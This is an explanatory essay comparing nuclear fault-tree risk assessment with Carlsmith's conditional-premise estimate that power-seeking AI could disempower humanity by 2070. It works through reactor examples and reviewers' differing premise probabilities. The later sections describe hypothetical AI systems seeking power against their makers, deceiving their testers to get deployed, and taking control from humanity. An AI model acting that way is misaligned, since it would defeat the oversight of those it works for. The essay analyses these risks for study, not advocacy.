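# Nuclear fault trees and multi-premise estimates of AI catastrophe compared

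## Two ways of splitting a catastrophe into steps, and what makes an estimate model-based

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the nuclear industry's method of estimating how often reactor accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid. They draw what could follow as an event tree, which branches on whether each safety system works. They then use fault trees to trace each system's failure back to pumps, valves and human errors. The method's founding document is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, which estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

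Some people who worry about artificial intelligence use a method that looks similar. They split a catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. This kind of argument is a conditional-premise chain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied six such probabilities to get a chance of about 5% that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results, by 2070. A year later Carlsmith raised the figure to more than 10%. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found the same method in work on nuclear war and on pandemics that might start in a laboratory.

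Both calculations multiply probabilities, but that alone doesn't make their results reliable. A 5% estimate can seem better justified when it is the product of six other numbers, but it still depends on where those six numbers came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that people reasonably learn to trust quantified risks more than verbal ones, because probabilities usually come from some grounded method, and that they extend this trust even to numbers that are guesses.

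The comparison also matters in practice because Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to adopt fault trees and event trees. They note that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already asked to model systemic risks. They too warn against giving numbers undue weight. Because AI has so little accident history, they expect many of the inputs to come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists.

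Splitting a problem into steps has advantages. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, credits another AI decomposition, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, with leading to "more justified probabilities", because it divides the possible outcomes better. That may well be right. An author who splits a question has to say what must happen for the answer to be yes, and critics can then challenge one step at a time. But the probabilities given to the steps can still be guesses, and reactor engineers spent about twenty years finding out what else they needed.

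### How reactor risk became a calculation

The first attempt dates from 1953, when General Electric ran the Hanford reactors in Washington state to make plutonium for weapons. Its statistics director there proposed treating a disaster as a "chain of events", examining each link and combining the results. The idea was sound, but according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, General Electric took eight months to realise that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and their failure data did not suit the method. The statisticians also knew too little about reactors, and the engineers knew too little about statistics.

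So the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on a poll of experts for the probability in WASH-740, its 1957 study of a worst-case accident. The study estimated that such an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the experts' answer as around one in a million per reactor per year, and quotes the AEC's admission that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Bartel adds that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that the probability could be known.

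An attempt to update the study in the mid-1960s went no better. One contractor concluded from a limited operating record that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second estimate combined judgment, failure data and block diagrams of the plant's systems, and put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 20 trillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency never published the update.

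By the early 1970s engineers had fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, and more operating data to put into them. Opponents of nuclear power kept citing WASH-740, a senator was asking for the unpublished update, and some of the AEC's leaders hoped that a new study would supersede the old one. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the new study. It took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

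The results of Rasmussen's study are the best argument for doing the calculation. In May 1973 Rasmussen won the commissioners over with a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. Wellock calls this estimate "more judgment than method" because Rasmussen had not yet done much fault-tree work. Fifteen months later, with the trees built, the draft study gave an accident probability of one in 17,000. Much of the risk came from events that had seemed minor, such as small pipe breaks and operator mistakes, and comparatively little came from the giant ruptures that designers had worried about.

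The two figures describe slightly different events. The 1973 guess covered only meltdowns with serious health effects, and the final report still put the chance of an accident causing ten or more early deaths at about one in 3 million per plant per year. The fault trees overturned the belief, which Rasmussen and the study's funders had shared, that a meltdown of any severity was a one-in-a-million event.

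The operating record alone could not have corrected it. US power reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, but even if the true rate had been as high as one in 500 per reactor-year, there would have been about a two-in-three chance of seeing no melted fuel in that time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured". Rasmussen's team therefore started with failures that were common enough to count, using data on pumps, pipes, valves, maintenance errors and operator errors to estimate the chance of failure in whole systems that had never failed.

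Critics attacked the result fiercely. In January 1979 the commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, partly because the summary had played down the uncertainties. But the method survived, and US regulators now routinely use PRA together with engineering judgment.

### Inductive, deductive and subjective estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can offer only three kinds of probability estimate.

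An inductive estimate rests on past observations of similar cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among drivers who live in the same city, or who also have the same age and type of car. The group it picks is called the reference class. A deductive estimate follows from a model of the world that both the forecaster and the sceptic accept. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes works out that a thief is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Because the only thing he can't predict is which bust holds the jewel, he can state the odds of an arrest exactly. A subjective estimate comes from the forecaster's own judgment, and the sceptic has to take it on trust or rely on the forecaster's track record.

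Asteroid strikes are the one interesting case they know of in which a deductive model works for an existential risk. People have observed thousands of small impacts. From these, researchers can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and extend the relation to impacts far larger than any directly observed. Separately, researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how much energy it would take to throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a prolonged period and ruin world agriculture. The frequency of impacts above that threshold is then an estimate of the risk. A sceptic can examine each step of this estimate, even though nobody has witnessed such an impact.

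Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why AI does not have the same standing. First, it has no usable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Second, there is no theory from which to calculate the risk. An asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the unknowns in AI concern technological progress and governance, and it is unclear how to model those mathematically. Some researchers have assumed that a human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid model and would have no bearing on loss of control even if it were true.

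Carlsmith, who takes the risk far more seriously, draws a related contrast with reactors. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that only subjective probability remains, and these estimates vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median specialist forecaster gave 0.38%. The participants' written reasons contained fairly ordinary speculation and essentially no quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasting as an academic exercise, but they object to basing policy on it, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 3%.

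Reactors, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss, do not fit this scheme neatly. Unlike an asteroid, a nuclear plant depends on people as well as physical processes. Operators can misread dials and maintenance crews can leave valves in the wrong position, and WASH-1400 included probabilities for both kinds of mistake. If human involvement alone ruled out a deductive estimate, it would also rule out much of PRA.

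The most direct reply came from Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that people make claims about unprecedented events all the time and that numbers improve those claims. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and numbers also let two people find out why they disagree. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Both say how much they would change their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worrier expects the attack and would barely change the estimate.

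The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original total. The mistake rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" and "more worried". But the benefit of using numbers is limited, since the sceptic could correct the figures in several ways, and arithmetic can't determine which correction is closest to the truth.

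Hickman's main real-world example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus forecasters put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while published commentary pointed in both directions. This is good evidence that a regularly updated probability can be more informative than a set of opinion pieces. It is weaker evidence about AI, because wars have many precedents and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters have shown skill in geopolitics.

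Hickman answers them more directly on asteroids. She argues that a robust case about a very unlikely event may be less useful for allocating resources than a rich body of speculative cases about a larger risk. Much of the value for policymakers comes from identifying the precursors of a catastrophe, and the exact figure for it matters less.

That is a defence of the numbers' usefulness, and one can accept most of it without changing one's mind about what they are based on. A probability may help a minister plan and a critic object even if it is based only on the opinion of the person who wrote it down.

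### Four working tests

The threefold division is too coarse for comparing what estimates are based on, because serious estimates mix the kinds. The asteroid calculation is partly inductive and partly deductive, and Rasmussen's team combined failure counts, engineering logic and a good deal of judgment. A more useful scale runs from model-based estimates, whose structure and inputs are largely determined by evidence that others can inspect and repeat, to judgment-based estimates, whose decisive inputs are the opinions of the people making them. The four tests below were made for this comparison and don't come from a published standard.

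1. Other people could re-estimate the inputs from records.
2. Something outside the analyst's opinion fixes the structure.
3. The list of scenarios has a boundary.
4. Observation could show parts of the estimate to be wrong.

The test of records is whether a second analyst could check the first analyst's figure. With a plant's maintenance logs, the second analyst can count how often a type of pump failed to start and compare the result with that figure. If the only source is a colleague's statement that something is 40% likely, the second analyst can offer a different number but cannot check the original.

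Structure matters because whoever chooses how to divide a problem into steps has some control over the answer. In a reactor, the pipes and wiring determine much of that choice. If two cooling pumps draw power from one electrical supply, any competent engineer who traces the drawings will find it. The result can therefore contradict what the analyst expected, as Rasmussen's did. Someone who divides the next fifty years of technology and politics into stages has more freedom, although some things do have to happen before others.

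A boundary on the scenarios matters because the total excludes the risk from any scenario the analyst omits. WASH-1400 argued on physical grounds that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, which narrowed the search to the ways of melting it. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that no one could prove the team had considered every accident sequence that mattered.

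The last test requires only that some parts of the estimate concern events that happen often or soon, so nobody has to observe the catastrophe itself. For example, a pump can fail more often than the analysis assumed, or a survey can find more mid-sized asteroids than the curve implies. Hickman's grid-closing cyberattack would also count, since its occurrence would be evidence against a forecast that had given it a 1% chance.

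Each test is a matter of degree. Pump records from the same plant are better than records from a similar plant, and those are better than an engineer's memory of how such pumps behave. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of reference classes. An insurer's estimate might shift by about 20% depending on which past data it uses, which is good enough for selling policies, but choosing the data gets harder as events become more unusual.

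An estimate can also do well on one test and badly on another. The contractor who estimated one accident in 500 years in the 1960s used operating data that others could have re-examined, but there was too little of it to support a firm conclusion. The rival estimate from the same period followed the layout of the plant's systems and filled the gaps with judgment, but its result was uncertain by a factor of 100 million.

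Beard and colleagues report a more recent case. Two analyses estimated the risk that research on altered flu viruses would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which somebody catches the virus in a laboratory and biosecurity then fails to contain it, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

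## How nuclear event trees and fault trees produce an accident frequency

The two flu analyses shared a two-step model, whereas a reactor analysis can cover thousands of accident sequences. Engineers do much of the work before they enter any probabilities. Their classic guide is the *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which developed from a training course for staff and contractors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

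An initiating event can lead to the same accident through several combinations of further failures. Each combination is a sequence with its own frequency. The NRC's 2016 guide *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the frequency of the accident as the sum of these sequence frequencies.

The aim of this example is to find how often a grid failure at an imaginary plant would end in serious damage to the fuel. The figures are round numbers to make the arithmetic easy. The plant's cooling pumps normally run on electricity from the grid, which fails 0.03 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start, and either can power the pumps by itself. Each generator has a 0.004 chance of failing to start and, once started, a 0.006 chance of stopping too soon. If both generators fail, the operators have a backup cooling system that needs neither the grid nor the diesels, but it fails one time in ten.

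### Core damage and its frequency

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) defines core damage as fuel damage so extensive that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped from the plant. Analysts need a more exact definition for their calculations, so they choose a physical threshold. For pressurized-water reactors, a common type, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants used the point at which the water level falls to the top of the fuel with no prospect of rising again soon. Any melting comes later. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it began about 40 minutes after the first damage.

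The core damage frequency is the expected, or average, number of such accidents per reactor per year. A plant that loses grid power 0.03 times a year will lose it about once every 33 years on average, but it could lose it twice in one winter. For very rare events, the average interval means little by itself, and Siu and colleagues call an interval of 10,000 years "a theoretical concept". The frequency is still useful because analysts can combine it with other numbers.

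In the example, only the loss of grid power has a frequency. The other figures are probabilities that equipment fails when the plant needs it. A frequency multiplied by probabilities is still a frequency, so the result is a rate per year.

### Drawing the event tree

A real plant's list of initiating events includes burst pipes, fires, floods, earthquakes and grid failures. Analysts group similar events into classes to keep the number of sequences manageable. Eide, Gentillon and colleagues studied losses of grid power at US plants from 1986 to 2004 and sorted them into four groups, according to whether the cause was in the plant, its switchyard, the wider grid or the weather.

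Each class gets an event tree. The imaginary plant's tree starts with the loss of the grid and has two branching points. At the first, either at least one generator supplies power and the fuel is safe, or both generators fail. If both fail, the second branching point is whether the backup cooling works. The tree therefore has three endings, only one of which is core damage.

The probability on each branch assumes that everything earlier on the path has already happened. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the rule that the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. A conditional-premise chain uses the same rule. The 0.1 for the backup cooling therefore has to be the chance that it fails in a plant that has lost its normal electricity supply, where batteries may be running down and the crew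 may be working by torchlight. A figure from routine tests in a fully powered plant could be too low.

The loss of both generators also needs a probability, but both fail together too rarely for analysts to get it by counting cases.

### Building the fault tree

Engineers calculate that probability with a fault tree, working backward from the top event, here the loss of power from both generators. They identify its immediate causes, then the causes of those, until they reach the basic events. Vesely and colleagues advise choosing a level of detail at which failure data are available.

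The example tree has an AND gate at the top, because the plant loses its diesel power only if generators A and B both fail. Each generator has an OR gate under it, because a generator fails if it doesn't start or if it stops too soon. The tree therefore has four basic events. A real tree would continue down to fuel valves, starting batteries and maintenance mistakes.

Each kind of gate has a formula:

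- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If the two failures are independent, this becomes P(A) × P(B).
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The subtraction stops the cases in which both happen from counting twice.

When the probabilities are small, analysts usually leave out the subtracted term, which is called the rare-event approximation. For one generator it gives 0.004 + 0.006 = 0.01. The exact figure is 0.009976, because a generator that never started can't stop too soon. The approximation never understates the risk, and Vesely and colleagues say it is generally within 10% of the exact answer when the chance that the system fails is below 0.1. It does not work for large probabilities. For two independent events with chances of 0.6 and 0.7, it would give an impossible combined probability of 1.3.

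AND and OR gates differ in meaning as well as arithmetic. The inputs to an AND gate together cause the output, whereas the inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of it. For example, a valve can be stuck closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test that somebody forgot to reverse, and each of these is a version of the event "valve stuck closed". Reviewers can use this distinction to find mistakes. If an input to an OR gate looks like a cause of the output rather than a version of it, Vesely and colleagues take that as a sign that the analyst has left out an AND gate.

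### Finding the minimal cut sets

Working up the tree one gate at a time gives the right answer only if no basic event appears in two places. In a real plant, the failure of one valve or electrical supply can appear in many branches. Analysts therefore convert the tree into its minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event but would not be enough if any one event were removed.

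Vesely and colleagues demonstrate this on a tree with three components, A, B and C. The top event requires two things to happen. The first happens if any of the three components fails. The second happens if C fails, or if A and B both fail. With a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, the top event is:

(A + B + C) · (C + A · B)

Both brackets are true if C fails, or if A and B fail together. Every other combination of failures that makes both true contains one of these two, so the expression simplifies to C + A · B. The tree has two minimal cut sets, C alone and A with B. A simple water supply has the same cut sets if A and B are pumps and C is a valve that both depend on.

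The conversion can change the answer a great deal. Suppose each pump has a 0.01 chance of failing and the valve has a 0.001 chance. The cut sets give 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. Treating the two brackets as independent would give 0.021 × 0.0011, or about 0.000023. That is too low by a factor of almost 50, mainly because it treats one valve failure as two separate events that both have to happen.

Cut sets are useful even before anyone assigns probabilities. Many safety rules require that no single failure disable a system, and engineers can check whether a system meets such a rule by looking for cut sets with only one member. In *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, Weglian (2026) recommends using the list of cut sets to check the fault tree for errors. If a plant has two identical pumps but only one appears in a particular kind of cut set, the analyst may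 have made a mistake.

The lists can become enormous. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. Analysts often discard the larger sets, which are usually much less likely. If each component has about a one in 1,000 chance of failing, a set of two has about a one in a million chance and a set of three about one in a billion. The WASH-1400 team kept only sets with one or two members when it calculated independent failures. However, analysts who discard sets can't tell how much probability they have left out.

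### Adding up the sequences

The two-diesel tree has four minimal cut sets, one for each pairing of a failure of generator A with a failure of generator B.

| Generator A | Generator B | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails to start | Fails to start | 0.004 × 0.004 | 0.000016 |
| Fails to start | Stops too soon | 0.004 × 0.006 | 0.000024 |
| Stops too soon | Fails to start | 0.006 × 0.004 | 0.000024 |
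| Stops too soon | Stops too soon | 0.006 × 0.006 | 0.000036 |
| | | Total | 0.0001 |

Without the rare-event approximation, the total would be 0.0000995, a difference of half a percent. The event tree then uses the total as the probability that both generators fail.

| Diesel generators | Backup cooling | Result | Times per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one works | Not needed | Fuel safe | 0.029997 |
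| Both fail | Works | Fuel safe | 0.0000027 |
| Both fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.0000003 |

The last line is 0.03 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or 3 in 10 million per year. The three lines add up to 0.03 because every loss of grid power is counted in exactly one of them.

This result holds only if the generators fail independently. Contaminated fuel, or the same maintenance mistake on both machines, could stop both at once and make the true figure much higher. Vesely and colleagues discuss systems like this, which no single failure can disable. They say that when dependence is strong, the calculated figure shows the best the design could achieve. It can help an engineer compare two designs but isn't a reliable estimate of how often either will fail.

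Analysts repeat the work for every other initiating event and add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage. Eide, Wierman and Rasmuson did the equivalent of the two-diesel calculation for real plants, using NRC models of all 103 operating US power reactors to estimate the core damage frequency from losses of grid power. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates of the core damage frequency from all causes for 61 US reactors. These ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, with a median of about 5 in 100,000. The imaginary plant's sequence would make up less than 1% of that median.

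### From core damage to harm

A calculation that stops at core damage is a Level 1 analysis. At Level 2, analysts estimate how much radioactive material would escape from the plant and how soon. At Level 3, they estimate the health effects and economic losses.

The later levels build on the earlier ones. If one core-damage accident in ten at the imaginary plant led to a large, early release, the frequency of such a release from this sequence would be 3 in 100 million per year. To estimate that fraction, Level 2 analysts still draw event trees, but they depend heavily on models of physical processes, such as how the containment building would respond to escaping steam. Level 3 analysts usually run many simulated releases under varying conditions.

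The NRC says the estimates become less precise at each step. It considers the uncertainties at Level 1 relatively small because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well. Engineers know less about how violently steam would escape from a broken pipe, and the harm to the public depends partly on wind direction.

Full Level 3 studies are large. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) describe one that the NRC carried out for a site with two pressurized-water reactors. It covered the reactors, including periods when they were shut down, and the pools and dry casks that hold used fuel. For accidents that begin with equipment failures, human errors or flooding inside the plant, the NRC found that the risk to the public was well below the limits in its health objectives.

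### Which component matters most

Once analysts have the cut sets, they can also calculate importance measures, which show how much each component contributes. In the National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991), the step that produces the frequencies also ranks the scenarios and components.

The Fussell-Vesely importance of a basic event is the share of the total risk that would disappear if the event could never happen. When probabilities are small, it nearly equals the share of the risk that comes from cut sets containing the event. The risk achievement worth is how many times higher the risk would be if the event were certain. For the imaginary plant, the two measures are as follows.

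| Basic event | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup cooling fails | 100% | 10 |
| One particular generator stops too soon | 60% | 100 |
| One particular generator fails to start | 40% | 100 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because every accident in this sequence requires several failures, and each failure's percentage includes the whole accident.

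The two columns rank the components differently, and an engineer would use them for different decisions. The Fussell-Vesely column shows where better reliability would help most. Halving the chance that the backup cooling fails would halve the accident frequency, to 1.5 in 10 million per year. Halving the chance that one generator stops too soon would lower it only to 2.1 in 10 million. Improving both generators this much would lower the frequency slightly more than improving the backup cooling, and the owner could compare the costs of the two options.

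The risk achievement worth identifies the equipment whose absence would raise the accident frequency most. If a crew takes one generator apart for repairs while the reactor is running, the frequency of this accident rises a hundredfold, to 3 in 100,000 per year, until the work is finished. Making the generators more reliable would not solve this problem, because the plant would still depend on the one that remains. Weglian suggests adding another way to do the same job or planning for operators to intervene.

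Rankings can also stop people from spending money in the wrong place. In one of Weglian's examples, a system has a failure probability of 1.01%, nearly all of it from one component that can disable the system by itself. If that component never failed, the figure would drop to about 0.01%. The figure would rise only to 1.04% even if another component were certain to fail. Weglian writes that calculating the total is "just the beginning" and that the more important question is what to do about it.

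*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that early in the Apollo programme somebody calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely. The result was unacceptably low. NASA looked only at this overall figure, which discouraged it from doing quantitative risk analysis until after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. A list of the largest contributors to the risk would have given the engineers something to work on.

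Another advantage of rankings is that some errors cancel out. If the grid near the imaginary plant failed twice as often as the analysts thought, the accident frequency would double but every figure in the importance table would stay the same. Siu and colleagues similarly point out that the difference between the core damage frequencies before and after a design change is less sensitive to many of the uncertainties than either frequency is, because both come from the same model.

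Siu and colleagues reject the view of some practitioners that the totals are meaningless and only the insights matter. Some NRC decisions use numerical limits on core damage frequency, and without numbers nobody could compare accidents started by a broken pump with those started by an earthquake.

The rankings also depend on the input probabilities. If the generators' true chance of failing to start were 0.008 instead of 0.004, starting failures would rank above running failures in the table. An owner who had relied on the original ranking would have improved the wrong part of the machine.

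## How a chain of conditional premises produces a probability of AI catastrophe

The imaginary plant's accident frequency was calculated from figures for generators and a backup cooling system, while Carlsmith based his 5% estimate on six probabilities he assigned to statements about the world by 2070.

The statements concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He calls a system aligned if it would not seek power in ways its makers did not intend.

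| Premise | What has to be true, given the earlier premises | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility | Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
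| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility is a personal forecast that draws on research at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith then worked. The main doubt about incentives is that collections of specialised programs might do the work without any planning system. Alignment difficulty gets only 40%, partly because Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them. The figure for high-impact failure allows for smaller accidents that would make people more cautious. Disempowerment also gets 40%, because a trillion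 dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far short of ending human control. Carlsmith writes of the 95% for catastrophe, "I haven't thought about this one very much."

Carlsmith calls the numbers subjective and unstable. The central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations seemed important that day. Using high-end figures for every premise gave an estimate of about 40%.

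By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall figure had risen above 10%, but the report kept the 2021 figures for the premises, so readers can't tell from it which ones changed. The disempowerment premise may be one of them. In a reply included in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Carlsmith considers revising that premise because, in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to do far worse. Doubling the premise's probability from 40% to 80% would by itself bring the total to 10.3%.

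### Why the multiplication is exact

If the six conditional probabilities are right, their product is exactly the probability that all six premises are true. The rule is the one that reactor analysts use along a branch of an event tree, applied five times over:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Three premises, A, B and C, are enough to see why. The probability of B given A is, by definition, P(A and B) divided by P(A). The product is therefore:

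P(A) × P(A and B)/P(A) × P(A and B and C)/P(A and B)

Multiplying the conditional probabilities cancels everything except P(A and B and C), whether or not the premises are independent. If strong incentives to build APS systems also make people careless about deploying them, the probability of high-impact failure should already include that effect, because it is conditional on the incentives existing.

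The result is the probability that all six premises are true, but AI systems could disempower humanity even if one were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats the result as a lower bound and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

Carlsmith's result also differs from a core damage frequency, which is a rate per year. It is a probability for the whole period up to 2070, because his first premise is about what will become possible by that date.

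### One path through an event tree

Carlsmith's argument can be drawn as an event tree with six branching points. At each one, the path continues if the premise holds and ends if it fails.

| Where the path ends | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| APS systems are not possible or affordable | 35% |
| They are, but incentives to build them are weak | 13% |
| Incentives are strong, but alignment is not much harder | 31.2% |
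| Alignment is much harder, but there is no trillion-dollar failure | 7.3% |
| There is such a failure, but humanity keeps its power | 8.1% |
| Humanity loses its power, but this is not an existential catastrophe | 0.3% |
| All six premises hold | 5.1% |

The probabilities on the tree's branches are not calculated from more basic events. The imaginary plant's 0.0001 chance of losing both generators came from a fault tree with four basic events. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty has no such calculation behind it, though the report contains some of the material for one. It describes several ways in which a misaligned system could look attractive to deploy: the system might deceive its testers, its owners might overestimate their ability to control it, or competition might push them to deploy it despite the danger. An engineer would put these under an OR gate and look for a probability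 for each, whereas Carlsmith weighs them together and gives a single probability.

This also limits what anyone can learn from the result. In fault-tree terms, the argument is a single AND gate with six inputs, so it has only one minimal cut set, and every premise has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%. Halving any of the six probabilities would halve the total. Risk achievement worth differs between premises, but for a single chain it equals one divided by the premise's probability, which gives 2.5 for alignment difficulty and for disempowerment, and 1.05 for catastrophe. It ranks the premises by how unlikely Carlsmith thought they were, which a reader could already see from the list.

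Others have divided the same argument into different premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith closely but includes the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. No diagram of the system exists that could show which list of premises is right.

### What remains if capable AI is taken for granted

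Suppose a reader is sure that APS systems will be feasible and that companies will have strong incentives to build them. The remaining four premises then give:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

If the premises about feasibility and incentives were certain, the estimate would rise from about 5% to about 10%, and evidence about those two premises alone could not raise it further. Yet evidence about them is the easiest to collect, because people can test what AI systems do and see what companies spend on them. The other premises concern how hard a technical problem will turn out to be, how governments and companies will react to accidents that have not happened yet, whether a disaster could grow into a permanent loss of control, and how bad that would be.

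The feasibility premise would be true even if the first APS system appeared in 2069, so the 40% for alignment difficulty has to cover both early and late arrivals. Carlsmith notes that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. Someone who expects the systems decades sooner has less reason for that optimism, and might reasonably end up above 10%. Soares told Carlsmith that humanity's odds would be much better if the technology came after 2070.

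### How far reviewers and forecasters disagree

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% (one in 5 million) to more than 77%. Six were at 2% or lower, and three were at 30% or higher.

The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of four of the reviewers and a group of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. Soares, who gave the highest figure, isn't included because Soares combined several of the premises.

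| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Wallace | Anonymous reviewer | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility | 65% | 75% | 10% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 95% | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
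| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | None given | 70% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% | 2% | 2% | 65% | 1% |

The lowest figure, from the philosopher David Thorstad, is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Most of the difference comes from two premises, alignment difficulty, where Thorstad's figure is 400 times lower, and disempowerment, where it is 80 times lower. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with many different goals would do so, and Thorstad sets out five challenges to such proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

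The estimates from Wallace and the anonymous reviewer show most clearly why it helps to split the question up. Both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would exist by 2070 but was very worried about them if they did. The anonymous reviewer thought the systems were almost certainly coming but that a trillion-dollar failure was unlikely. If both learned that APS systems were feasible, the anonymous reviewer's estimate would rise to about 2.5% and Wallace's to about 17%, assuming Wallace would count a permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe.

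The comparison also shows that sharing a structure does little to constrain the answer. Two engineers with the same cut sets can disagree about a generator's failure rate, but rarely by a factor of 400. The six answers may also not be separate judgments, since Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gives every premise a higher probability than Carlsmith does.

The superforecasters' figures come from a project that the forecasting company Good Judgment ran with funding from Open Philanthropy. By May 2023 the group thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build APS systems, would have strong reasons to do so and would find them hard to align. But given those conditions, the group's figures imply a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe, compared with 25% for Carlsmith's.

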